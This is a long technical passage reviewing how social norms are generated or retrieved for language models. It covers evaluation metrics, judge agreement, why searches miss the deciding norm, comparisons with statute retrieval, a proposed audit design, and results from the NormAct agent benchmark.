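Zhang and colleagues compared search with generation using models from 2026. Their generator is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Each example pairs a scenario written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the norm that applies to it. In 521 examples where someone breaks the norm, the target text also describes which part of the conduct conflicts with it and gives the reason for the custom if the source includes one. Training took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor because it adjusted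 only a small set of added parameters.

For each new question, the generator writes up to three norms. A separate model, the responder, then uses the question and the norms to write the answer. The main responder was Qwen3.5-4B, which was not trained on norms.

Zhang and colleagues split the training targets into 2,016 separate statements to search. BM25 or a dense encoder picked the top three. These went either straight to the responder or to an untrained copy of the generator, which took them as input and wrote its own norms.

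Of the two main test sets, SafeWorld supplied 483 questions, each with one reference norm. In 407 of them, the conduct described breaks that norm, so finding it usually means finding the norm that affects the verdict. CultureBank supplied 1,885 questions, each with a description of a custom drawn from TikTok or Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues also used SOCIAL, which has 2,315 multiple-choice social studies questions.

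### NormScore, Coverage and Faithfulness

A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the scoring. For NormScore, it compared a supplied norm with the reference norm for the same scenario. A 4 meant that the two norms had the same meaning, including who must do what and under which conditions. A 2 meant that an important condition, person or action was missing or wrong. A 0 meant that the supplied norm was unrelated to the reference or contradicted it. Dividing this rating by four gives a score from 0 to 1.

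The judge also rated relevance, which combined whether the norm addressed the issue in the scenario and whether it was useful for responding. This rating therefore doesn't separate sharing a topic with the scenario from affecting the verdict. The overall score is stricter because it takes conditions into account, but it depends on the reference, so a norm that applies well can score 0 if the reference is a different norm.

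Coverage and Faithfulness score the responder's answer instead. The judge lists the *nᵢ* normative claims in answer *i* and counts the *mᵢ* that match the reference. For *N* answers,

Coverage = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*mᵢ* > 0]

Faithfulness = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *mᵢ* / max(*nᵢ*, 1)

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose one answer makes four claims, one of which matches, a second makes one claim, which matches, and a third makes none. Coverage is 2/3, or 67%, and Faithfulness is (0.25 + 1 + 0)/3, or 42%. If the first answer added six more claims that don't match, Coverage would stay at 67% and Faithfulness would fall only to 37%.

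For SafeWorld, the judge received the answer and the reference norm but not the question. It could therefore check whether a norm in the answer matched the reference norm, but not whether an unmatched norm applied to the person who asked.

### What search and generation achieved

The table gives the scores, in percent, for the same responder with different sources of norms.

| Norms supplied to the responder | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness | CultureBank Coverage | CultureBank Faithfulness |
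|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Top three from BM25 | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
| Top three from dense search | 49.1 | 27.8 | 50.1 | 15.4 |
| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| Untrained generator with BM25 results | 66.3 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 21.6 |
| Untrained generator with dense results | 68.3 | 42.5 | 69.0 | 20.9 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
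| Trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

Retrieved norms made the answers worse on every measure in the table. CultureBank Coverage fell particularly sharply, from 81.3% to 45.3% with BM25. Perhaps the responder wrote about the three retrieved norms and left out others that it would have mentioned without retrieval. The prompt included a warning that the retrieved statements might be irrelevant, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

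However, this is a weak test of search because the collection was small. Its 2,016 statements, derived from only 610 norms, cover 124 countries and regions, or about 16 statements for each. NormBank is about 77 times as large. The SafeWorld questions also came from a different source, so the collection probably lacked the right norm for many of them.

Many of the statements were also poor candidates for retrieval. The examples about broken norms contributed 521 sentences about how someone's conduct departed from a custom and 240 that give a reason, together about 35% of all the statements before Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates. One such sentence, about a visitor in Iraq who follows the host into a side room, refers to an invented scene and is hard to use anywhere else. The collection was suitable for what Zhang and colleagues wanted to check, which was whether the trained generator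 did better merely because it had seen those 610 norms.

The generators also had an advantage on SafeWorld. For most of the questions, their instructions were to identify the norm that the conduct violates, which revealed that something was wrong. The searches and the responder did not get this hint. It may explain part of the 20-point gain in Coverage from the untrained generator. Training added another 4 points of Coverage and 10 of Faithfulness.

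Fine-tuning the responder itself was less effective on SafeWorld, with 58.8% Coverage and 39.1% Faithfulness, but it produced the highest Faithfulness on CultureBank, at 34.9%.

In another comparison, larger commercial models wrote the norms for the same small responder.

| Norm generator | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness | SOCIAL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 | 94.9 |
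| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4 | 53.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9 | 45.9 | 94.2 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-9B | 76.8 | 53.2 | 97.7 |

With Opus 5.5 as the generator, the answers included the reference norm most often, but a smaller share of their claims matched it. Opus supplied either more off-target norms or more norms that apply but aren't the reference, and the faithfulness score can't distinguish the two. Opus also ran at a low-effort setting, so its scores may understate what it can do.

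Zhang and colleagues also scored the generated norms directly. On SafeWorld, the NormScore was 0.586 for the trained generator, 0.571 for the untrained one with three examples and 0.478 for the untrained one alone. With search results in the prompt, the untrained generator fell to 0.443 (BM25) or 0.451 (dense). The best of these scores equals about 2.3 out of 4, only a little above the level for a norm with an important part missing or wrong. On Moral Stories, the untrained generator with three examples scored higher than the trained one (0.852 against 0.831), although the trained generator's wording was closer to the references.

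These scores are for the norms that the generator wrote after reading the search results, not for the retrieved statements, so the experiment provides no precision figure for either search.

A higher NormScore didn't guarantee better answers. A trained generator with 4 billion parameters scored higher on held-out norms than the one with 9 billion (0.848 against 0.828), but its norms led to lower Coverage and Faithfulness on both SafeWorld and CultureBank.

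The trained generator improved SafeWorld answers from all fourteen responders. Among the Qwen models, the gain in Coverage shrank from 36.4 points for the smallest to 13.5 for the largest. On the SOCIAL questions, the largest Qwen model scored slightly lower with the norms (98.9%) than without them (99.3%).

### Human judges, model judges and references

Zhang and colleagues checked the model judge against two human annotators on 50 SafeWorld questions. The annotators scored 200 answers from four systems without knowing which system wrote each one.

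| Source of the answer | Coverage, judge | Coverage, people | Faithfulness, judge | Faithfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 52.0 | 51.0 | 29.2 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned responder | 64.0 | 55.0 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 80.0 | 75.0 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| Trained generator | 70.0 | 73.0 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The human annotators' scores mostly agreed with the judge's, although the judge scored the fine-tuned responder's Coverage 9 points higher than they did. For Faithfulness, the annotators started from the judge's list of claims and corrected it, so their scores are not fully independent of the judge's. They scored Coverage before seeing the judge's output.

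Human annotators scored the untrained generator with three examples highest on both Coverage and Faithfulness. The trained generator scored 2.0 points lower on Coverage (95% interval from 14 points lower to 10 points higher) and 1.8 points lower on Faithfulness (from 13.0 lower to 9.4 higher). With 50 questions, these results are too uncertain to tell which generator is better. Both beat an answer without norms, since the trained generator scored 22 points above that baseline on Coverage (interval from 9 to 35).

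The trained generator's lead on the full set is also small. It beat the generator with three examples by 2.7 points in Coverage, or 13 of the 483 questions. When the judge scored the trained generator's answers a second time, it changed its Coverage decision for 6.8% of them, about 33 answers, and its exact Faithfulness score for about 40%. The changes largely cancelled out, but average scores still moved by up to 1.8 points, which is not much smaller than the lead. Three examples in a prompt may be about as good as training.

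Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The annotators had a kappa of 0.68 on Coverage. Since they gave about 64% of the answers credit, chance agreement would be around 54%, so they must have agreed on roughly 85% of answers. Their kappas with the model judge were similar (0.67 and 0.71). The judge was therefore about as reliable as another person at deciding whether an answer contains a given norm.

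Deciding whether a norm applies is probably harder without a reference to compare it with. To prepare CultureBank, Zhang and colleagues had Claude-based annotators keep only questions whose description contained a relevant norm. A second pass, which did not see the first decisions, rechecked 604 of the accepted questions from topics with low acceptance rates and kept 358 (59%). These were probably the hardest cases, but the result shows that relevance judgments can be unstable even when the same kind of model makes them twice. No person checked the final set.

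There is less evidence on how far people agree about relevance. Ziems and colleagues had new workers label rules of thumb (RoTs) without seeing the conversation. Agreement on four kinds of label, such as how severe a violation would be, ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, but these figures don't cover the relevance ratings.

People can disagree sharply about the norms themselves. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, analyzed 400 RoTs from Social Chemistry 101, for each of which 50 people had estimated how many people would agree with it. They measured the annotators' consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

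α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The human annotators had an α of −0.032. The eleven language models agreed with each other slightly more, with α between 0.109 and 0.155 depending on the prompt.

Alpha can also be low when most answers fall into the same one or two categories, because the items then differ little from one another. So the figure doesn't prove that the annotators answered at random. But if people differ this much about how widely a norm is held, they may also mark norms as irrelevant because they don't share them. The Moral Integrity Corpus protects against this by telling annotators to assume that the RoT is true. It is unclear whether Social Chemistry 101's raters received a similar instruction.

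Another problem with NORMCRAFT's scores is that SafeWorld has only one reference norm for each question, but several norms usually apply to a situation. If an answer about visiting a mosque correctly covers shoes, clothing and photography, but the reference is about shoes, its Faithfulness is 33%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a claim that doesn't match the reference isn't necessarily false.

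Coverage has the opposite weakness, because one match is enough. On CultureBank, the responder reached 81.3% Coverage without any norms and 81.6% with the trained generator. Without norms, its Faithfulness was 17.2%, so on average only about one claim in six matched the description. A long answer that lists many customs will often include a matching one by luck.

### Estimating an off-target rate

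None of these studies reports what share of the norms returned by a search fail to apply, but their average ratings set upper limits. In Social Chemistry 101, at most 50% of the ratings for retrieved RoTs were the lowest possible. For retrieval in the Moral Integrity Corpus, the equivalent limit is (5 − 3.65)/4, or 34%, and it is 45% if a rating of 2 also counts as off target. The true shares could be much lower. Both retrievers are also several years old and had no reranker.

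The other available percentages measure different things. T5's 28% is for generated RoTs and doesn't fit the average well. With the trained generator, 47% of the claims in SafeWorld answers didn't match the reference, but these are claims in an answer rather than norms supplied to the responder, and some of them are valid norms. NormBank's raters rejected about 45% of its entries because the conditions didn't lead to the label, so those norms are wrong rather than off target.

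Even if the off-target rate for single norms were reliable, a system that supplies several norms would be more likely to include an off-target one. In the two older studies, raters saw one RoT at a time. If each norm has an 11% chance of being off target, and the chances are independent, a set of five has a 44% chance of containing at least one off-target norm. If each has a 28% chance, the figure is 81%. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, since lower-ranked results tend to be less relevant.

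The rate of off-target norms also depends on how many situations call for a norm, and the test sets consist mostly of situations that do. Ziems and colleagues began with 653,100 pairs of prompts and replies and kept 93,542, or 14%, after filtering for moral content and for replies that made sense. Zhang and colleagues kept 1,885 of about 20,700 CultureBank records.

In everyday use, an assistant would encounter the kinds of remarks that the filters removed. Suppose that one remark in seven calls for a norm, and that 20% of the norms supplied for those remarks are off target. A system that supplies a norm for every remark would then be off target 89% of the time. Nearly all of those errors would come from remarks that needed no norm, so reliably skipping the search for such remarks would prevent more errors than improving the ranking.

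## Why a search can miss the norm that decides the case

A norm that the search misses is harder to catch than an irrelevant one that it returns. A reader or a later program can notice that a returned norm doesn't fit and ignore it, but nothing on the list shows that another norm is missing.

Suppose someone writes, "I brought peanut biscuits to the office, where one colleague has a severe nut allergy", and asks whether that was all right. A search returns four norms: it's kind to bring homemade treats to work, you should offer them to everyone, you should clear up crumbs in a shared kitchen, and you should take leftovers home. All four apply, and a program that reasons from them will approve of the biscuits. It lacks the norm "You shouldn't bring food to work that could make a colleague seriously ill".

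### The removal test

To test whether a norm is the deciding one, take the set *A* of all the norms that apply and the verdict *v*(*A*) that a careful person reaches with all of them. Then remove one norm *n* and ask for the verdict again. The norm is deciding if

*v*(*A* without *n*) ≠ *v*(*A*)

In a real bank, *n* has to stand for all the wordings of a norm. If the bank holds ten versions of the rule about making colleagues ill, removing one changes nothing, even though the rule clearly settles the case.

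Sometimes no single norm passes the test. When a student eats a sandwich in a library's reading room, the ban on eating and the norm against distracting people are each enough to make it wrong, so removing either one doesn't change the verdict. In such a case, a search misses something important only if it returns neither norm.

Relevance ratings can't show that a norm is missing because raters score only the norms on the list, usually one at a time. The four norms about the biscuits could all get the top rating, whether the rater looks for a shared topic or checks that each norm's conditions hold. Precision would then be 100%, and recall would be 80% if only five norms in the bank apply.

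The more norms apply to a situation, the less likely a search is to return the one that decides the case. Suppose 20 norms apply and a search returns five of them, without favouring the deciding one. All five apply, so precision is 100%, but the list includes the deciding norm only a quarter of the time.

### Banks with norms for only one side

The bank may not contain the deciding norm. Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, had this problem with Social Chemistry 101. They wanted to predict whether each of 30 very active users of r/AmITheAsshole would call the behaviour in a post acceptable, and to explain each prediction with a rule of thumb (RoT). This required RoTs both for and against the behaviour.

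They report that many of the situations had few rules of thumb, and that most of these had rules supporting only one side, but they don't give the exact shares. This is unsurprising, since the corpus's writers didn't have to cover both sides.

To fill the gaps, Lee and Goldwasser kept the action in an RoT and replaced the judgment, for example changing "It is okay" to "It is not okay". They gave every situation five RoTs this way. The changed RoT gives the opposite verdict but no new reason for it. In the biscuit example, this would turn "It's kind to bring homemade treats to work" into "It's unkind to bring homemade treats to work", which is generally false and doesn't mention the allergy. Lee and Goldwasser acknowledge that many of the added RoTs are too similar to the originals to help much.

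The RoTs barely improved the predictions. A model that used only the situation had a macro F1 of 59.1 out of 100, and one that also used the RoTs scored 59.7. Adding the user's past comments instead gave 60.8, and using both gave 61.1. The missing considerations may be one reason for the small gain, but the models also had fewer than 500 examples per user on average.

The study also suggests that a model's internal weights can't replace the removal test, because the RoT with the most weight doesn't always settle the verdict. Lee and Goldwasser checked how often the verdict agreed with that RoT. They agreed 36% of the time for the model that used only situations and RoTs, and 56% of the time for their main model.

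This is stronger evidence against some search designs than others. A program that finds the most similar stored situation and reuses its RoTs, like the retriever that Forbes and colleagues built, copies a one-sided list into its answer. A program that searches all the RoTs may find the other side under a different situation. For example, the rule about making colleagues ill might be stored with a post about someone who came to work with flu.

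### Paraphrases that fill the list

Even when the bank has the deciding norm, other norms can push it off the list by appearing several times. Suppose a search ranks the entries for the biscuits like this:

| Rank | Norm | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It's kind to bring homemade treats to work. | sharing |
| 2 | It's nice to bake for your colleagues. | sharing |
| 3 | You should offer treats to everyone in the office. | including everyone |
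| 4 | It's thoughtful to share your baking at work. | sharing |
| 5 | It's rude to offer food to only some of your colleagues. | including everyone |
| 6 | You should clear up crumbs in a shared kitchen. | tidiness |
| 7 | You should take leftovers home. | leftovers |
| 8 | You shouldn't bring food to work that could make a colleague seriously ill. | safety |

The top five contain only two ideas, and neither is a reason against bringing the biscuits. If the program keeps the best entry for each idea, the top five become the entries ranked 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8, which include the deciding norm. To do this, it has to fetch more than five entries before it merges those that express the same idea. If every idea had four wordings that ranked together, the idea in fifth place would first appear at rank 17.

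Repeating a norm in different words can also help, because a norm with ten wordings has ten chances to resemble the query. But this helps common norms most, since many workers will have written them, while a norm for an unusual condition may appear only once.

There is little evidence on how often paraphrases push a deciding norm out of the search results. Lee and Goldwasser print one list of five RoTs about abortion in which two differ only in their openings, "It's wrong to" and "It's not allowed to", so the list holds at most four distinct ideas.

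### Negation, exclusion and added conditions

Norms often depend on small words such as "not", "unless" and "if", but text embeddings change little when these words are added or removed. *NevIR*, a 2023 test, measures this weakness for negation. It uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as one about a locked box and one about an unlocked box. Each pair has two queries, one for each document. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so a random order scores 25%.

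*NevIR* (2023) reported that embedding models and word-matching systems did worse than chance on a test of negation. A system that ignores negation can score below chance because it ranks the same document first for both queries in a pair, which earns no credit. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and added newer systems.

| System | Type | Both queries right |
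|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | word matching | 2.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | embedding | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | embedding | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | reranker | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | language model that reorders the documents | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | language model that reorders the documents | 77.3% |
| People | | 100% |

GritLM was the only embedding model that beat chance. The systems that read the query and the document together did much better, though many smaller ones still scored below 50%.

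Training on such pairs raised an embedding model to about 50% but made it worse at ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to exclusion, where a query names something the user doesn't want. Training the embedding model on negation did not improve exclusion, nor did training it on exclusion improve negation. Only the reranker improved on both.

The exclusion queries came from *ExcluIR* (2024), a set of 3,452 hand-checked queries, each with one document that answers it and one that the user wants to avoid. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) ran these queries with four embedding models on a collection of 90,406 documents. The right document was among the top five for about 94% of queries, and the unwanted one for 73% to 89%.

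Their remedy is to have a language model extract the unwanted part of the query, *q*ₓ, and to subtract its similarity to the document:

score(*d*) = sim(*d*, *q*) − β · sim(*d*, *q*ₓ)

With β = 0.3, the unwanted document appeared in the top five for only 39% to 54% of queries, and the share of queries that found the right document fell by at most about half a percentage point. With β = 1, the unwanted document almost disappeared, but the search found the right one only 78% to 84% of the time, averaged over several list lengths.

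*CoDeR* (Yin, Tang and Du, 2026) adds a second encoder, trained to score whether a document satisfies the condition in the query, and combines its score with the usual topic score. On the paper's negation test, the best existing method ranked a document that violates the condition in the top two for 73% of queries, compared with 49% when the second encoder was used.

These tests show that embeddings often fail to distinguish a norm from its opposite, but this doesn't always make the search miss the right norm. In the exclusion test, the top five results nearly always included the right document along with the wrong one. A program that reads both norms carefully could choose between them. The search misses the deciding norm when the list is short or when the opposite norm appears in several wordings.

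An added fact can have the same effect. Take two situations:

1. I opened a letter addressed to my flatmate while she was away.
2. I opened a letter addressed to my flatmate while she was away, as she had asked me to.

The norm against opening other people's post determines the verdict in situation 1, and the permission determines it in situation 2. The scores below are invented to show how a search might rank the norms.

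| Norm | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| You shouldn't open other people's post. | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| It's wrong to read a flatmate's letters. | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| You should respect a flatmate's privacy. | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| It's fine to open someone's post if they have asked you to. | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The added words raise the last norm's score, but only enough to move it from fourth place to third. A search for the top two norms would return two prohibitions in both situations.

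Geometry limits how much a small change in the query can alter the ranking. If *u* and *u*′ are the vectors of the two situations, and *p* and *q* those of two norms, the gap between the norms' scores can change by at most

‖*u*′ − *u*‖ · ‖*p* − *q*‖

Suppose that all the vectors have length one, the two situations have a cosine of 0.99, and the first and last norms in the table have a cosine of 0.8. The gap between those norms' scores can then change by at most 0.14 × 0.63, or about 0.09. The gap was 0.14 in situation 1, so adding a phrase that moves the situation's vector this little could not put the permission first. An encoder that placed the second situation further from the first would avoid this, but similar wording usually leads to similar vectors.

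### Combinations that one vector can't reach

A dense search returns the entries nearest to a single point, so it can return a particular set of norms only if some point is closer to all of them than to any other norm. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that the size of the vectors limits how many different sets a search can return.

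Suppose a bank has *n* entries with vectors of length one and *d* numbers each. For every possible set of *k* entries, there should be a query that scores each member at least 2γ higher than any entry outside the set. Weller and colleagues showed that this requires

*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries from *n*. The proof is short. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required margin forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^*d* balls fit, and there can't be more sets than balls.

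For a bank of 260,000 norms, with sets of five and γ = 0.1, this limit requires vectors of only about 24 numbers, far fewer than common encoders produce. The limit would matter for much larger sets. With 100,000 entries and sets of 1,000, the minimum is 2,334 numbers.

However, the formula gives only a minimum, and in practice vectors need more numbers. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit every pair among 100 entries, each vector needed more than 18 numbers, although the formula gives 4. By extrapolation, they estimated that vectors of 768 numbers could handle all pairs among about 1.7 million entries. A real encoder would do worse because it has to derive its vectors from text.

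The gap between theory and practice is clearest in LIMIT, a test that Weller and colleagues designed to be easy to understand. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has two correct documents. These pairs are drawn from the documents of only 46 people and include almost every possible pair.

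The embedding models returned at most about 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25 was nearly perfect because the query and the correct documents share a word. In a smaller version with only the 46 documents, the best embedding model returned fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all the documents, answered every query correctly. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most of the embedding models.

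LIMIT is a harder test than a search for norms because its pairs are arbitrary, whereas norms that apply together often share a topic. But the norm that decides the case is often about something else. In the biscuit example, most of the norms are about sharing food, and the deciding one is about making people ill. A single vector for the situation has to be close to both kinds of norm. A program could avoid this by running separate searches for "homemade food at work" and "a colleague with a severe allergy" and combining the results.

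### When the link takes a step of reasoning

The rule about food that could make a colleague ill doesn't mention nuts or allergies. To see that it applies, a reader has to know that peanuts can make someone with a nut allergy ill. A search can miss the rule even if its encoder handles negation and conditions well, because the connection depends on knowledge about the world.

*BRIGHT*, a 2024 test with 1,384 queries, covers this problem in subjects such as economics, psychology and coding. *QReason* (2026) still uses it to evaluate rerankers. For the part based on StackExchange, annotators followed links in good answers to the web pages those answers relied on. They then searched Google for pages on the same topic that did not meet the asker's need, as *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes. A system that matches only on topic has trouble telling the two kinds of page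 apart.

The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for right answers near the top. If a query has one right document, ranking it first scores 100, ranking it fifth scores 39, and leaving it out of the top ten scores 0. The best system in *BRIGHT* (2024) averaged 24.3. Adding a language model's reasoning to the query improved the results, but the best was still below 30. Those figures are two years old, and newer systems have probably done better.

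### Recall in the search for statutes

Written law is a closer comparison, because legal experts have recorded which articles apply to particular cases. *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) uses 283 questions from Greek bar exams. For each question, the search has to find the articles cited in the official solution among 6,308 articles.

In one of their cases, the deciding norm is clear. A man with a heart condition goes to the only pharmacy open at night, and the pharmacist refuses him medicine because of a personal dispute. Another man hits the pharmacist and gives the patient the medicine. The question is which crimes the pharmacist and the second man committed. Under the official solution, the second man acted in defence of a third person, which is covered by Article 22 of the Greek Penal Code. Without that article, a program would probably find him guilty of assault.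 But the facts describe a pharmacy, a quarrel and a blow, so articles on violence or medicines may well look more similar to them than Article 22 does.

*STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,543 questions that members of the public asked about Chinese law, with 55,348 articles to search. Annotators first translated the everyday facts into legal terms. A pet bite, for example, became damage caused to another person by a domestic animal. They then kept the smallest set of articles that was enough to answer the question. This is close to a search for deciding norms, since an article that is on topic but unnecessary doesn't count.

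The table compares the recall of several searches.

| Law | Search method | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | BM25 | 16% | 36% |
| Greek | Gemini-001 (best embedding model) | 48% | 77% |
| Greek | Qwen3-8B, after a language model rewrote the query | 44% | 73% |
| Greek | BM25 in ten rounds, directed by a language model | 52% | 67% |
| Chinese | BM25 | 39% | 65% |
| Chinese | Encoder trained on questions written by GPT-4 | 52% | 80% |
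| Chinese | Encoder trained on the annotators' labels | 61% | 91% |

Even the best of these methods missed at least 39% of the correct articles when they returned ten results. With five results, which is closer to the number norm systems supply, the best encoder for Chinese law found 52% of the correct articles.

Rewriting the query helped BM25 most, raising its recall at 100 from 36% to 60% on the Greek questions. In the ten-round method, a language model also read the results, kept the useful ones and searched again, which took about 27 minutes per question on a single desktop computer. The model discarded some correct articles that the search had found, so a filter can also remove the deciding norm.

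These figures apply only partly to norm banks. In searches of both statutes and norms, a description of particular events has to lead to a general rule, and an exception may decide the case. But norms should be easier to find because they use everyday words, while statutes use technical terms. A legal code also usually states a rule once, so paraphrases don't fill the search results, but the search has fewer wordings to match.

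A norm bank may also lack the norm that applies, whereas Beta and colleagues removed the eleven questions whose solutions cited an article outside their collection. Their queries average 290 words and include irrelevant facts. The Chinese queries average 27 words, which is closer to a one-line situation, but the encoders in that test are from 2024 or earlier. Neither study used a reranker.

Recall counts an article that adds a detail as much as one that reverses the verdict, so these figures don't measure how often a search misses the deciding norm. They do make it unlikely that a norm search with five results nearly always includes that norm.

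### An audit that would measure the miss rate

The published labels in Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank don't mark which norm decides a case. Auditing a search would require identifying the deciding norm for each of a sample of new situations and then checking whether the search returns it.

Researchers could collect 400 situations that are not in the bank and attach a yes-or-no question to each, such as whether the narrator acted acceptably. Posts from r/AmITheAsshole would be easy to find, but they over-represent quarrels, so about half of the situations should come from uneventful daily life. If the search missed the deciding norm in half of all situations, a sample of 400 would estimate that rate to within about five percentage points.

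To label the deciding norms, two annotators who haven't seen the bank would each give a verdict and write down every norm that bears on it. Another annotator would then get the combined list with one norm removed and give a verdict. If the verdict changes, the removed norm is a deciding norm. If no single removal changes it, the annotators would look for a group of norms whose removal does, as with the sandwich in the reading room.

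The bank is too large to read through, so finding these norms in it takes more work. The researchers could run several kinds of search, combine the top 50 results from each, and have annotators mark every wording of the deciding norm. They should also search with the annotator's sentence, which is already worded like a norm. If nothing turns up, the norm is probably missing from the bank.

Su and colleagues had two annotators per question and measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, which is moderate agreement. They dropped the questions on which the annotators disagreed. An audit of norms should keep such cases and report them separately, because people often disagree about everyday conduct and dropping these cases would leave the easier ones. If two annotators reach opposite verdicts, the researchers could record a deciding norm for each verdict and require the search to return both.

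**Recall at *k*.** For *N* situations, the miss rate is

miss@*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [no wording of the deciding norm for situation *i* is in the top *k*]

where the square brackets work as in the formula for Coverage. Suppose that the deciding norm is in the top five for 200 of the 400 situations, lower in the ranking for 140, and missing from the bank for 60. The miss rate at five is 50%. A perfect search could reduce it to 15%, and only new entries could reduce it further.

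The researchers could then change one part of the search at a time and measure the miss rate again:

| Possible cause of a miss | Change to test |
|---|---|
| The bank lacks the norm | Add the annotators' norms to the bank |
| Paraphrases fill the list | Merge paraphrases before counting to *k* |
| The encoder ignores a negation or condition | Rerank the first 500 results with a model that reads both texts |
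| One vector can't be near all the norms | Search separately for each fact and combine the results |
| The link needs a step of reasoning | Have a language model infer the consequences of the facts and search with those |

For 100 of the situations, the annotators could also write a second version that changes one fact and reverses the verdict. For example, opening a flatmate's letter becomes acceptable if the flatmate asked for it to be opened. If the top five norms are the same for both versions, the search results don't reflect the fact that changed the verdict.

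The labels would take time but not a large budget. The law students who annotated the Chinese questions handled about four an hour. At that pace, two annotators who each labeled all 400 situations would need 200 hours in total, plus time for the removal tests and for checking the search results.

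## Whether supplying a norm changes what a system decides or does

Finding the norm that decides a case does not help if the system ignores it. Some researchers therefore run the same system with and without norms and compare how often it answers or acts as people expect.

Researchers disagree about why systems fail. Some think models aren't given the right norm, so better retrieval would fix most failures. *Align on the Fly* leans this way, because most of the models it tested did better with the correct rule than with the retrieved ones. Others think models already know most everyday norms but don't notice which facts in a scene make one relevant. Zhao and colleagues hold this view. Their agent rarely followed a norm after receiving five norms from NormBank, but usually did after receiving a sentence or two about the scene.

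### The same scene with different kinds of help

*NormAct* has eleven types of task, each with 50 scenes, in which an agent can reach its goal with or without breaking an unstated norm. In one type, a friend asks the agent to find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. In another, the agent is lost and has to ask for directions, and some of the people nearby are talking to each other.

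A language model that can interpret images plans the agent's actions. It receives a first-person picture, a second picture that numbers the objects, the goal, and a list of 18 possible actions, such as knocking on a door or speaking to someone. It has up to three rounds to plan and act. One check determines whether the agent reached the goal, and another determines whether it followed the norm at every step. Joint success, the share of scenes that pass both checks, is the most informative score because an agent that never moves can follow a norm such as staying out of a bedroom without reaching a goal such as finding a ball.

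Zhao and colleagues first ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on all the scenes without mentioning norms. The agents reached the goal in 67.4% of runs and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 runs, they reached the goal by breaking the norm.

They then compared six conditions with Gemini 3 Pro as the planner. The scores are percentages.

| Help | Goal reached | Norm followed | Joint success |
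|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| General reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Cue written by a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Specific rule, such as to use the crosswalk | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The specific rule serves as the oracle norm, so the gain it produced is a reasonable estimate of what a perfect search could achieve. Retrieval delivered this share of it:

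(24.5 − 21.6) / (70.4 − 21.6) = 2.9 / 48.8 ≈ 6%

For joint success, the share is 9%. The general reminder, which stated no rule, produced 45% of the gain in norm-following, and the description of the facts produced 93%.

The 2.9-point difference amounts to 16 of the 550 scenes, and each scene ran only once per condition. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −2 to +8 points for the difference, so retrieval may have had no effect.

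### What the search looked for

The search built its query from the goal, the visible objects and the location. After reranking, the program put the top five norms at the start of the planner's prompt as hints.

This query probably leaves out the facts that make a norm relevant. For the lost agent, it would include the request for directions, the people in view and the place, but not the fact that two of the people are talking to each other. NormBank could contain a good norm about interrupting, but nothing in the query would match it.

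The specific rule was part of the planner's task, as in "Remember to use the crosswalk when crossing the road", while the retrieved norms were given as background hints. A planner will probably follow a request more reliably than a hint, so some of the 46-point gap between the two may come from this difference in form rather than from the choice of norm.

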